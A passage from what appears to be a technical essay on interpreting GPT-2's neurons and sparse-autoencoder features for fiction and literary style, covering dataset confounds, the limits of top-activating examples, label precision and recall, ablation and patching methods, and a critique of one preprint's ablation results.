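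The genres are very unbalanced. Bandy and Vincent counted the files in each genre folder and compared the counts with those for BookCorpusOpen, a newer collection from the same website. The table combines some of their smaller categories.

| Genre | BookCorpus | BookCorpusOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 18.0% |
| New adult, young adult and teen | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 17.2% |
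| Thriller and mystery | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Vampires | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Horror | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Adventure | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Literature | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Humour | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Historical | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Other | 3.8% | 1.4% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because some books have more than one genre. Authors seem to have chosen their own books' genres.

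These shares affect which books appear among a unit's top examples. If a unit responded equally to every kind of novel in BookCorpus, about five of its top 20 books would still be romances, and about one such unit in eight would have eight or more. A researcher who checked many such units would soon find one that looked like a romance unit. The top 20 would usually contain no historical fiction, because BookCorpus has only 178 historical files.

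*Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019) rejected BookCorpus, saying that most of its books were romances, which overstates the share that Bandy and Vincent counted. It also rejected Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, because the English is dated. A coordinate that separates Gutenberg novels from Wikipedia might just be detecting old-fashioned prose. But Gutenberg has the advantage of including both fiction and non-fiction from the same period.

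### Crossing the source with the concept

A better design varies the source and the concept separately. All the texts should be about the same subject, such as the Napoleonic Wars, so that topic doesn't become another confound.

| | Invented events | Real events |
|---|---|---|
| Books | historical novels | narrative histories |
| Wikipedia | plot summaries of those novels | history articles |

Plot summaries are about fiction but are not works of fiction, so this design also helps to separate topic from genre. Suppose three units had the following average values, which are invented:

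| Unit | Historical novels | Narrative histories | Plot summaries | History articles | What it may track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | books as a source |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | invented events |
| R | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fiction as a genre |

If the researcher compared only novels with history articles, all three units would show the same difference of 4. The other two groups distinguish the units and can also expose some grammatical confounds. For example, plot summaries are usually in the present tense, so a unit for the past tense would be high on every group except plot summaries.

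Unit R may still track dialogue rather than fiction, because novels also contain the most dialogue. The researcher could check this with fiction that has no dialogue and non-fiction that has plenty, such as interviews or memoirs. If the unit tracks fiction, its activation should stay high on the fiction and low on the non-fiction.

All the passages should be the same length and come from the middle of each work, away from copyright notices and chapter headings. It would also help to use the same style of quotation mark throughout, rejoin split contractions, and remove Wikipedia's headings and citations. Passages by the same author should go into the same half of the data, or a coordinate could pass the test by responding to that author's style.

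The researcher should then pick the coordinate using one source and test it on another, with fiction and non-fiction in both. For example, they could choose it by comparing Gutenberg novels with Gutenberg histories, then test it on short stories and essays from present-day magazines. If the AUC were 0.80 on new Gutenberg texts but 0.55 on the magazines, the coordinate would mostly track something particular to older books. Picking a coordinate from the magazines and testing it on Gutenberg would show whether the problem lies with one of the sources.

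Sahoo and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the same activations predict the source. Here, that means testing how well they distinguish narrative histories from history articles, which are both non-fiction. If a coordinate separates those two as well as it separates novels from narrative histories, there is little reason to call it a fiction coordinate.

Finally, the search needs a baseline that doesn't use GPT-2. A simple classifier can count the words and punctuation marks in each passage and learn which ones are typical of fiction. It should use the same training and test passages as the search. Since a coordinate gives only one number per text, a single count, such as quotation marks per 1,000 words, is also a fair comparison.

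Suppose quotation marks predicted fiction in the magazines with an AUC of 0.85, and the best coordinate did so with an AUC of 0.75. The coordinate might still be part of how GPT-2 represents fiction, since the model has to work from the same words and punctuation. But the result would not suggest that the coordinate tracks more than dialogue. To test whether it does, the researcher could pair each fiction passage with a non-fiction passage that has the same number of quotation marks, then check whether the coordinate is still higher on the fiction.

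## What do the top-activating examples leave out?

Choosing better texts changes what can appear at the top of a unit's ranking, but the top is still a tiny part of it. A residual coordinate has a value on every token, so in a collection of three million tokens, its 20 highest examples cover one token in 150,000. A label based on those 20 might also fit the rest, but the examples can't show whether it does. Even for a unit that is nearly always off, 20 examples cover very little of its activity.

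### Love, television or titles?

Feature 130 of Bloom's sparse autoencoder for the input to layer 10 of GPT-2 small has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "phrases related to love and romance", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to famous television shows and movies". A researcher looking for romance would keep or discard the feature depending on which label they read.

The feature may instead respond to titles in general, such as those of films, books and songs, and each label may describe the titles that one explainer model happened to focus on. The ten tokens whose scores the feature raises most are "Lonely", "Murder", "Love", "Wonderful", "Feeling", "Fairy", "Pretty", "Certain", "Seasons" and "Witches". All ten start with a capital letter, while the ten it lowers most, such as "podium" and "redundancy", are in lower case. "Murder" and "Witches" have little to do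 with love, but all ten words could easily appear in a title. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the words the feature promotes, not the texts that activate it.

Neuronpedia's figures for the feature come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.142% of those tokens, or about 4,470. If each top example shows one of these, 20 examples cover less than half a percent of them.

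The explainer models were probably given even less. Both labels come from a method that *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The explainer is given a feature's top five examples and prompted to continue the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". Five passages that name romantic films would fit the labels "love", "films" and "titles" equally well.

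As an invented example, suppose the feature's activation is around 10 on 200 tokens in the titles of love stories and around 5 on the other 4,270 active tokens, which are in titles of every other kind. If the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, the top 20 examples will all come from love stories. A reader would call this a romance feature, although love stories account for less than 5% of the tokens that activate it.

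### A coordinate that looked like an apostrophe detector

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* looked for the residual coordinate that best represented an apostrophe in a Pythia model by taking the two highest and two lowest values on an apostrophe in a short test text. Both of the highest values and one of the lowest belonged to outlier dimensions. The other low value, which was strongly negative, belonged to coordinate 21.

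A large share of the tokens at the extreme end of coordinate 21's range were apostrophes, but apostrophes explained very little of the variation in the middle and lower parts. Someone who read only the extreme examples would have called it an apostrophe coordinate, a label that doesn't explain most of its values.

Superposition would produce this pattern, because a very large value usually requires one concept with a large weight on the coordinate, while a moderate value can come from many unrelated combinations of smaller contributions.

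The researchers compared coordinate 21 with one of their SAE features, which was active mostly on apostrophes. Tokens that activated the feature weakly were similar, such as other punctuation marks. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, and picked coordinate 21 because apostrophes activated it most strongly, so the comparison doesn't show how often coordinates behave this way.

### Precision and recall of a label

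A label is in effect a prediction that the unit will be active on texts that fit the label and inactive on all others. It can therefore fail in two ways, which two numbers measure:

precision = active texts that fit the label / all texts that fit the label

recall = active texts that fit the label / all active texts

Precision and recall are swapped here relative to their definitions for a one-unit probe. A probe uses the unit's activation to predict the concept, while here the label predicts the unit's activation, so the probe's precision is the label's recall.

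*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. IoU, in the last column, is the number of pictures that activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
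|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit fires on every mention of a pet and on nothing else. The label "animal" would have the same recall as "pet", and the label "dog" would have the same precision. Even an uninformative label like "text" would have perfect recall for any unit in GPT-2.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that showing people a unit's top examples and asking whether a label fits them measures only recall. It also covers only the top of the unit's activation range. For example, all five of feature 130's top examples might fit the label "love and romance" even if the feature really responds to titles. The label would then have low recall, because most titles aren't about love, and low precision, because most passages about love contain no title.

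### Automatic labels for 307,200 neurons

OpenAI's 2023 project applied this kind of reading to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the reader. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the three steps:

1. Explain: run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, find the five that contain the neuron's highest activations, and show them to GPT-4 with the activation of every token. GPT-4 then writes a short description.
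2. Simulate: give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score: calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes a typical label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Someone searching for fiction could not tell from this label whether the neuron is for film reviews or for stories with characters in them.

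OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 480 randomly chosen neurons, with a weaker model as the simulator, and the average score was 0.12, a correlation that accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, where neurons tend to respond to particular words, so the highest-scoring labels probably wouldn't help someone looking for a genre.

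People can find these labels much more convincing than their scores warrant. Five of the paper's authors rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, comparing each explanation with activations in OpenAI's online viewer. GPT-4's explanations averaged about 4.4 out of 5. In a separate test on neurons from the same group, its explanations had an average correlation of only 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain part of the gap, but a label can also fit the displayed examples and predict the neuron's other activations poorly.

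### Testing the best-scoring labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured the precision and recall of 300 labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether they activated the neuron. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

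On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the texts that fitted a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the texts that activated it didn't fit the label. The labels were still far better than chance, with an F1 of 0.56 compared with zero for randomly assigned labels.

A poor label can look plausible. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labeled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

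The study counts any activation above zero as active, which is a strict test of recall because a barely active neuron counts as much as a strongly active one. This doesn't account for the low precision, though, because the neuron didn't count as active on "Thursday" or "magenta" even with such a low threshold.

OpenAI's scores missed many of these errors because each was based on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision could be as low as 0.5. But if 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is only about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the label could get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it wasn't useful for telling which labels were more accurate. That is a little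 less surprising because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1.

Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", as does the romance label for feature 130. A divorce notice is arguably related to love, so the label's precision depends on whether the person checking it counts one as a match.

The researchers also tested whether the labels help find neurons that GPT-2 XL uses. In one task, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of neurons whose labels were about locations with activations from a prompt about another place, then checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the exception, but the effect was still modest.

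Groups of neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words had a much larger effect on the answers, so the poor result is partly a failure of the labels. But these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

### Which scores detect a bad label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on units in vision and language models. They started with the best available label for each unit and the list of inputs that fit it. They randomly removed half the inputs from the list to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added random inputs until the list was twice as long to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

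Only five scores did so consistently: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when half of the inputs were top examples and half were random, the mix OpenAI used. With that mix, the correlation fell for only about 60% of units when the label became too broad, compared with nearly 100% when the sample was uniform.

Two scores that are useful for searching, the difference in means and AUC, favour labels that are too narrow because most units are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 0.142% of tokens, and a label covers half of those tokens and nothing else. The AUC would still be about 0.9996, because nearly all the tokens outside the label are inactive, but the correlation would fall from 1 to at most 0.71. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the same label would have an AUC of about 0.83, so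 AUC is much safer for comparing balanced sets of stories and news reports than for checking a label on ordinary web text.

A uniform sample avoids the bias of top-and-random sampling but is often too small. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored each unit on only 640 tokens. Feature 130 would be active on fewer than one token, on average, in a random sample of that size, and about 40% of such samples would contain no active tokens. The researchers therefore used top-and-random samples for their main results. Scores were much lower when they used only random excerpts, though their SAE features still scored higher than the residual coordinates.

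### Attempts to write better labels

One approach is to restrict the language of the labels. Boggust and colleagues designed a notation with separate symbols for an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a category of meaning. A label can also specify the context, such as politics. The labeller must therefore specify either the word "fiction" or texts that discuss fiction, whereas "references to fiction" could mean either.

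They tested the notation on features from Bloom's GPT-2 small autoencoders and on a Gemma model. Overall, it was about as accurate as ordinary language, and on GPT-2 it did better on most measures than the method that produced feature 130's labels. But they gave the explainer model only the top ten examples, so a more precise label could still describe the wrong pattern.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to label features, testing each label by how strongly texts written to match it activate the feature. The model proposes several labels for a feature, and another model writes the texts. Further training uses the label with the highest activation as a good example and a plausible label with a lower activation as a bad one.

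Tests on Gemma and Llama models show that a fluent label can be badly wrong. For one Llama feature, GPT-5's label on Neuronpedia was third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written to match it, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of that kind produced an activation of 12.44. The highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature was about 3.

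Texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the intended feature 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. SAEExplainer's labels did better, at 27% to 58%, but even in the best case about two in five texts did not activate the feature.

Generating texts from a label mainly tests its precision. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such tests favour overly narrow labels, and SAEExplainer's training may encourage this because it rewards only the highest activation. Another Llama feature was first labelled "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts generated from that label succeeded. After two rounds of training, the label described the construction, commissioning, cancellation and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and every text succeeded. The score would be just as high if half of the feature's activity had nothing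 to do with the Royal Navy.

### How to check a label

To find out what feature 130 does, a researcher can start by dividing its activation range into bands, from barely active to the maximum, and reading a random sample from each. The results then need to be weighted by the number of tokens in each band, because the lower bands usually contain far more. The figures below are invented, except for the total count of about 4,470.

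| Share of maximum activation | Active tokens | Fit "love and romance" |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 50 | 95% |
| 60–80% | 150 | 80% |
| 40–60% | 400 | 40% |
| 20–40% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0–20% | 2,870 | 10% |

About 19 of 20 examples from the top band would fit the label. The simple average across the five bands is 49%, but the label's recall over all active tokens is only 18%, because most active tokens are in the bottom band. With 20 examples per band, the 18% estimate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

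Weak activations may be mostly noise, in which case they shouldn't count as much as strong ones. An SAE feature's contribution to the rebuilt residual stream is proportional to its activation, so it is reasonable to weight each token by its activation too. In this example, weighting raises the figure to about 32%. It would be best to report both the weighted and unweighted figures.

For a residual coordinate, the bands should cover the whole range, including the negative end. Tokens in the middle of the range can be divided by rank into equal groups, with smaller groups at the two extremes.

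Measuring precision requires texts that fit the label and were chosen without regard to their activations. For romance, the researcher could take passages that readers have independently identified as love scenes and count how many activate the feature. For fiction, they could use ordinary short stories, including ones with no unusual vocabulary or dialogue.

Inactive texts are also useful when writing the label. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAE features in vision models in *From Activation to Intervention*. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar images would activate the feature more, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one model and a set of bird photographs, its accuracy was 63% with a written label, 66% with the top examples, and 73% with both top and low-activating examples. Nobody seems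 to have repeated this test on GPT-2, but it would be easy to try with text.

The next step is to write counterexamples, which are texts designed to make competing labels give different predictions. OpenAI improved its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. For feature 130, four sentences would be a good start:

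| Sentence | Love and romance | Famous shows and films | Words in titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He had loved her since the summer they met." | active | inactive | inactive |
| "The network cancelled the country's most popular soap opera." | inactive | active | inactive |
| "The gallery bought a painting called *Lonely Witches*." | inactive | inactive | active |
| "They cried at the end of *Love Actually*." | active | active | active |

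The last sentence is the least informative because all three labels predict the same result, yet sentences like it might fill the top five. The researcher would need many versions of the other three, with different names, subjects and word order, since a single sentence could activate the feature for an unrelated reason. Altered top examples that no longer activate the unit are also worth keeping because they show which change stopped the activation, but Foote and colleagues' program discards them.

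Finally, annotators judging whether a text fits the label shouldn't know how strongly it activated the unit. The researcher should shuffle texts from all the bands with inactive ones and mark one token in each, because marking only active tokens would reveal which texts activated the unit. Annotators should see the text before the marked token but not after it, since GPT-2 can't use later tokens. Each passage should be long enough to make its genre clear. At least two annotators should judge each text, and none of them should have written the label. It would also help to hide each text's source collection, which the readers in the BERT study knew.

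The annotators should also judge some labels borrowed from other features, without knowing which ones are borrowed. If feature 130's label, "love and romance", fits 18% of its active tokens and a borrowed label fits 15%, it probably isn't a romance feature.

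## Does a neuron that responds to literary prose help GPT-2 write it?

Even a correct label for when a unit is active doesn't describe how it affects the text GPT-2 produces. An MLP neuron's effect depends on its output weights, which are separate from the input weights that determine its activation. A neuron that is active throughout a novel could make literary words more likely, make them less likely, or add something that later layers don't use. For example, the year neurons in GPT-2 medium are active when a year may come next, but they lower the scores of years.

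A residual coordinate has no output weights. It affects the text only through the later components that read it, so its activations are even weaker evidence of its effect. To measure the effect of either kind of unit, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes.

### Four ways to change an activation

Suppose a residual coordinate averages 50 on stories and 40 on news reports. To test whether GPT-2 uses the difference, we run a story through the model and replace the coordinate's value.

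| Method | Replacement value | Change in this example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 50 to 0 | zero means "no information" |
| Mean ablation | the unit's average over a dataset | 50 to 45, if half the texts are stories | the average is a neutral value |
| Resampling | its value on a randomly chosen text | 50 to about 40 or 50, depending on the text | a value from one text makes sense inside another |
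| Activation patching | its value on a deliberately chosen text | 50 to 40, using a matching news report | the two texts differ only in the property of interest |

Setting an MLP neuron to zero is fairly natural, because it is nearly off much of the time. Setting this coordinate to zero changes it by five times the difference between stories and reports, so the output might get worse for reasons unrelated to fiction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation typically pushes a network outside its normal range of activations.

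Mean ablation and resampling stay closer to that range, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they remove only information that varies across the dataset. If we averaged over stories alone, we would replace a value of 50 with 50 and wrongly conclude that the coordinate doesn't matter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests searching for the best constant instead of assuming it is zero or the average.

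The choice of replacement value can change the result a lot. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons (values inside the attention heads) in Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% with resampling. Their resampling was unusually harsh because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

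*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations, because the choice of texts controls what changes. For example, a story and a news report could both stop at "'I never saw him,' she", and GPT-2 might favour "whispered" as the next word in the story and "told" in the report. Copying the coordinate's value from the story into the report tests whether that value is sufficient to make "whispered" more likely. The "an" neuron passed a test of this kind. Copying the value from the report into the story tests whether GPT-2 needs the story's value to favour "whispered".

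The two tests can disagree. If two units both signal "story" and either is enough, changing one of them in the story will have no effect, but copying either into the report will work. If GPT-2 needs both signals, changing one will have an effect, but copying only one will not. Other components can also partly make up for a unit that researchers have disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation hides about 70% of the original effect.

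They also warn that a patch can seem to work when it has only damaged the model. If we measure the score of "whispered" minus the score of "told", a patch that breaks the model may raise the difference by lowering the score of "told", so it is worth checking both scores separately.

### A search for literary style in GPT-2 medium

In the preprint *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched the 32,768 MLP neurons in layers 16 to 23 of GPT-2 medium one by one for those that respond to literary prose, then tested them by ablation. The preprint does not cover residual coordinates.

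The literary text was Herman Melville's *Bartleby, The Scrivener*, a story of about 14,000 words. For comparison, Enkhbayar had GPT-4 write another 14,000 words in the same style, then split both texts into overlapping 512-token chunks, 156 from the original and 153 from the imitation. The search averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk and ranked the neurons by Cohen's d.

In the preprint, Enkhbayar reports that 27,122 neurons distinguished the texts at p < 0.05, and that removing 50 of the highest-ranked neurons in layer 21 raised a "style score" from 0.793 to 0.997, a 25.7% improvement. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose can hinder GPT-2 from writing it, perhaps because they impose constraints that make its writing stiffer.

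The general point behind the claim is correct, but the experiment doesn't support the claim itself, and some of the figures contradict each other.

| | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect size | 1.4, in layer 18 | 3.12, in layer 21 |
| Average effect size | about 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Threshold for significance | p < 0.05 | p < 0.00000001, after correction for multiple tests |
| Neuron 3395 in layer 18 | one of the ten strongest, chosen for ablation | missing from the list of the 20 strongest |

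The average of 0.1 might be an average of positive and negative effects that partly cancel, but the other conflicts have no obvious explanation.

The 27,122 neurons must have been counted using the uncorrected threshold, p < 0.05. With this many chunks, a neuron needs an effect size of about 0.22 to pass that threshold and about 0.65 to pass the corrected one. If 27,122 neurons had passed the corrected threshold, the average effect size would be at least 0.54, which is higher than either average in the preprint.

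### Why so many neurons passed

Chance alone would produce only about 1,600 significant neurons, so correction for multiple testing isn't the main problem. The 27,122 neurons are about 83% of those tested, and it's very unlikely that so many of GPT-2's late neurons are about literary quality. A more plausible explanation is that the two texts differ in many other ways. One is a human-written text from 1853, with spellings like "to-day", and the other is modern text from a language model. They may also differ in punctuation, vocabulary and the amount of dialogue. Any of these differences could shift a neuron's average, and the design can't separate them from literary quality.

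The highest-ranked neurons fit this explanation. According to Enkhbayar, three of them respond to short words such as "said" and "took", and two respond to commas and conjunctions between clauses. Another responds to participles and to phrases that describe a noun. These features appear in Melville's prose, but they are also common in nonliterary writing. Enkhbayar also says that no single neuron represents literary style.

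Even those descriptions need checking, because two of the three passages the preprint quotes as examples from the original story aren't in it. One says the clerk Turkey displays "a peculiar habit", but Melville introduces him as "a short, pursy Englishman of about my own age". If the two passages came from GPT-4's imitation, they would show the neurons responding to the text on which the neurons are supposed to be less active.

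The p-values are also too small, because overlapping chunks aren't independent. The story is about 20,000 tokens long, so 512-token chunks that overlap by 128, as the preprint describes, would give only about 50 chunks. Getting 156 would require a new chunk every 128 tokens, so neighbouring chunks most likely overlapped by 384 tokens. Most tokens would then be counted four times, and the story has only enough text for about 40 chunks that don't overlap. With 40 independent chunks per group, a neuron would need an effect size of about 0.44 to reach p < 0.05, twice what it would need with 156.

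Even separate chunks would all come from one story and one set of imitations. For a claim about literary prose in general, the sample size is therefore closer to one text per group than to 156.

### Does removing 50 neurons improve the prose?

Enkhbayar used zero ablation while GPT-2 was generating text. The results for layer 21 depend on how many neurons were removed:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
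|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better |

In a separate test, removing neurons from layers 19 to 22 at the same time made the score 20.7% worse. The abstract reports the 25.7% improvement but not this result.

Random variation could explain much of the pattern. GPT-2 picks each token partly at random, and the preprint's evaluation uses only three prompts with 250 tokens of output each. If removing one neuron really made the score 13.4% worse, a second removal would be unlikely to cancel that almost exactly. It seems more likely that the score varies by 10% or more from one sample to the next. The preprint doesn't report how much the score varies when no neurons are removed, or what happens after removing 50 random neurons, so we can't tell whether 25.7% is unusual.

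The score is also a poor measure of literary quality. It combines the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas. A damaged model that repeated "he sat, and he sat" for a whole page would score very well. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the score may explain some of the paradoxical results and that human judgment would be better.

Another of the preprint's experiments suggests the opposite. Multiplying the activations of the top 20 neurons in each layer by 2.5 raised all three components of the style score: the share of short words rose from 38% to 46%, the average sentence length from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and the density of commas by 37%. If these neurons interfered with literary prose, amplifying them should have made the text less literary by this measure. The amplified and removed neurons may not have been the same, but it is hard to see how both results could support the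 preprint's conclusion.

The prompts are also a problem. The first is the opening of the story, up to "for the last thirty years has". In the sample from the unmodified model, GPT-2 continues with "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men" and then identifies them as law-copyists. This is almost word for word what Melville wrote, although the prompt mentions neither copyists nor the law. Unless the sample is mislabelled, GPT-2 had probably memorised the passage. If so, the test measures how ablation affects recitation, not style. The other two prompts are supposed to come from the story too, but they don't appear in it.

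Many late MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium probably have different average activations on this story than on GPT-4's imitations, and some of the strongest seem to track short words and punctuation. The ablation results don't show whether any of these neurons help or hinder literary writing.

A better test would measure how well GPT-2 predicts unseen literary prose with and without the neurons, which avoids the random sampling and style score involved in judging generated text. If the neurons help produce such prose, removing them should worsen predictions more on literary texts than on other writing, and more than removing 50 random neurons with similar activations does. The test would take little compute, since the original took about eight hours on one GPU.

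### Choosing neurons by their response or by their effect

Better-controlled studies have found a similar gap in newer models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they forced the most concept-selective single MLP neurons to high values, the output got worse but didn't move towards the concept. The neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one representative model, they separated texts with and without their concept by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but only about 2 on new data.

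The same study compared two ways of choosing neurons for Chinese and English. One ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, and the other by how differently they responded to the two languages. When neurons were ranked by effect, removing the Chinese ones hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English ones clearly hurt English more in only five. The ranking by response was tested in nine models, and each language showed a clear effect in seven. The choice of ranking could therefore change what a researcher concludes about the same model.

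In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured the gap more directly. They gave 60 statements from a personality questionnaire to Llama 3 8B and asked it to name the trait each one described, such as extraversion. They then raised the activations of the neurons most selective for a different trait and lowered those of the neurons for the correct trait.

For some traits, a probe on the model's activations switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers switched at most about half the time, and often to a trait the researchers weren't targeting. Even that required changing 30% of the units across the whole model. When the researchers intervened in only one layer, its answers almost never switched to the intended trait.

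The probe result is less impressive than it sounds, because the neurons write to the residual stream that the probe reads, so setting 30% of a layer's units to extreme values is almost certain to change the probe's output. The weaker effect on the answers is more informative, although naming a trait from a list is still much simpler than writing in a particular style.

Single neurons can affect a model's output, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied prompts for which the correct answer is a state capital. In most examples, changing the strength of one neuron made the state, such as "Texas", the top answer instead of its capital. The researchers had chosen the neuron by its estimated contribution to the answer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) likewise chose neurons by their ability to produce the desired behaviour, and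 could steer models with only 4 to 32 of them.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) used both approaches on models that sometimes call software tools unnecessarily. Changing the neurons with the largest weights in a probe did not have significantly more effect than changing control neurons (p = 0.238). Changing neurons chosen by their contribution to the output worked much better. In one Qwen model, it cut the rate of calls to non-existent tools from 53% to zero, while a matched random intervention raised the rate to 58%.

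Neurons chosen for their effect can be expected to have one, so these results are most convincing when the researchers test the neurons on new examples and compare them with random neurons. Still, the results suggest that a search for neurons that help GPT-2 write fiction should rank neurons by how much they change its predictions on fiction, not by how strongly they respond to it.

### Opposite effects on single examples

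An average effect can be misleading even when it is real. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The effect held on average, but the feature was involved only when the person giving the milk was named first. In another case, adding a direction to a model's activations smoothly increased the intended behaviour on average but decreased it in a significant fraction of examples.

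The same could easily happen with a neuron for literary prose. Suppose removing it lowers a style score by 0.3 on seven of ten prompts and raises it by 0.5 on the other three. The average is a drop of 0.06, which would look like a small but consistent contribution to style, even though the neuron might help with narration and hinder dialogue. With only three prompts, as in the Melville experiment, a researcher would have little chance of noticing this difference.

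The simplest precaution is to plot the effect on every prompt and report the spread along with the average. If the effects fall into two groups, the researcher can form a hypothesis about the difference and test it on new prompts. Trying different ways to divide the original prompts until one looks convincing would bring back the problem of multiple tests.

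## Does searching over directions find what single neurons miss?

A search over directions can find a concept that GPT-2 spreads over hundreds of coordinates. But because there are infinitely many directions, it also has many more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. A linear probe is fitted to labelled texts to find one direction, while a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels.

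### What a linear probe adds

For a text with activation vector x, a linear probe for fiction calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the text is fiction, w contains one weight per coordinate, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels the highest possible probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. In the earlier example with three coordinates, the weights (2, −2, 0) and b = 0 give both stories a probability of 88% and both news reports 12%.

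A probe helps most when many coordinates each contain a little information. Suppose 100 coordinates each have a Cohen's d of 0.2 between fiction and non-fiction, with independent noise. Any one of them ranks a fiction text above a non-fiction text only 56% of the time, so a neuron-by-neuron search would probably miss all 100. Their sum has a d of 0.2 × √100 = 2 and ranks the fiction text higher 92% of the time.

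A probe's weights don't reliably show which individual coordinates carry the concept, though. If one coordinate contains a fiction signal plus some unrelated fluctuation, and another contains only the fluctuation, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. The second coordinate then has a large negative weight even though its values have nothing to do with fiction. Methods that rank neurons by their probe weights can therefore pick neurons unrelated to the concept.

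### Control tasks

A probe on GPT-2 small has 769 adjustable numbers, so it can nearly always fit any labels on 769 or fewer texts, even random ones. Only its accuracy on new texts is informative, and even that can mislead if the probe has memorised something that also appears in the test set.

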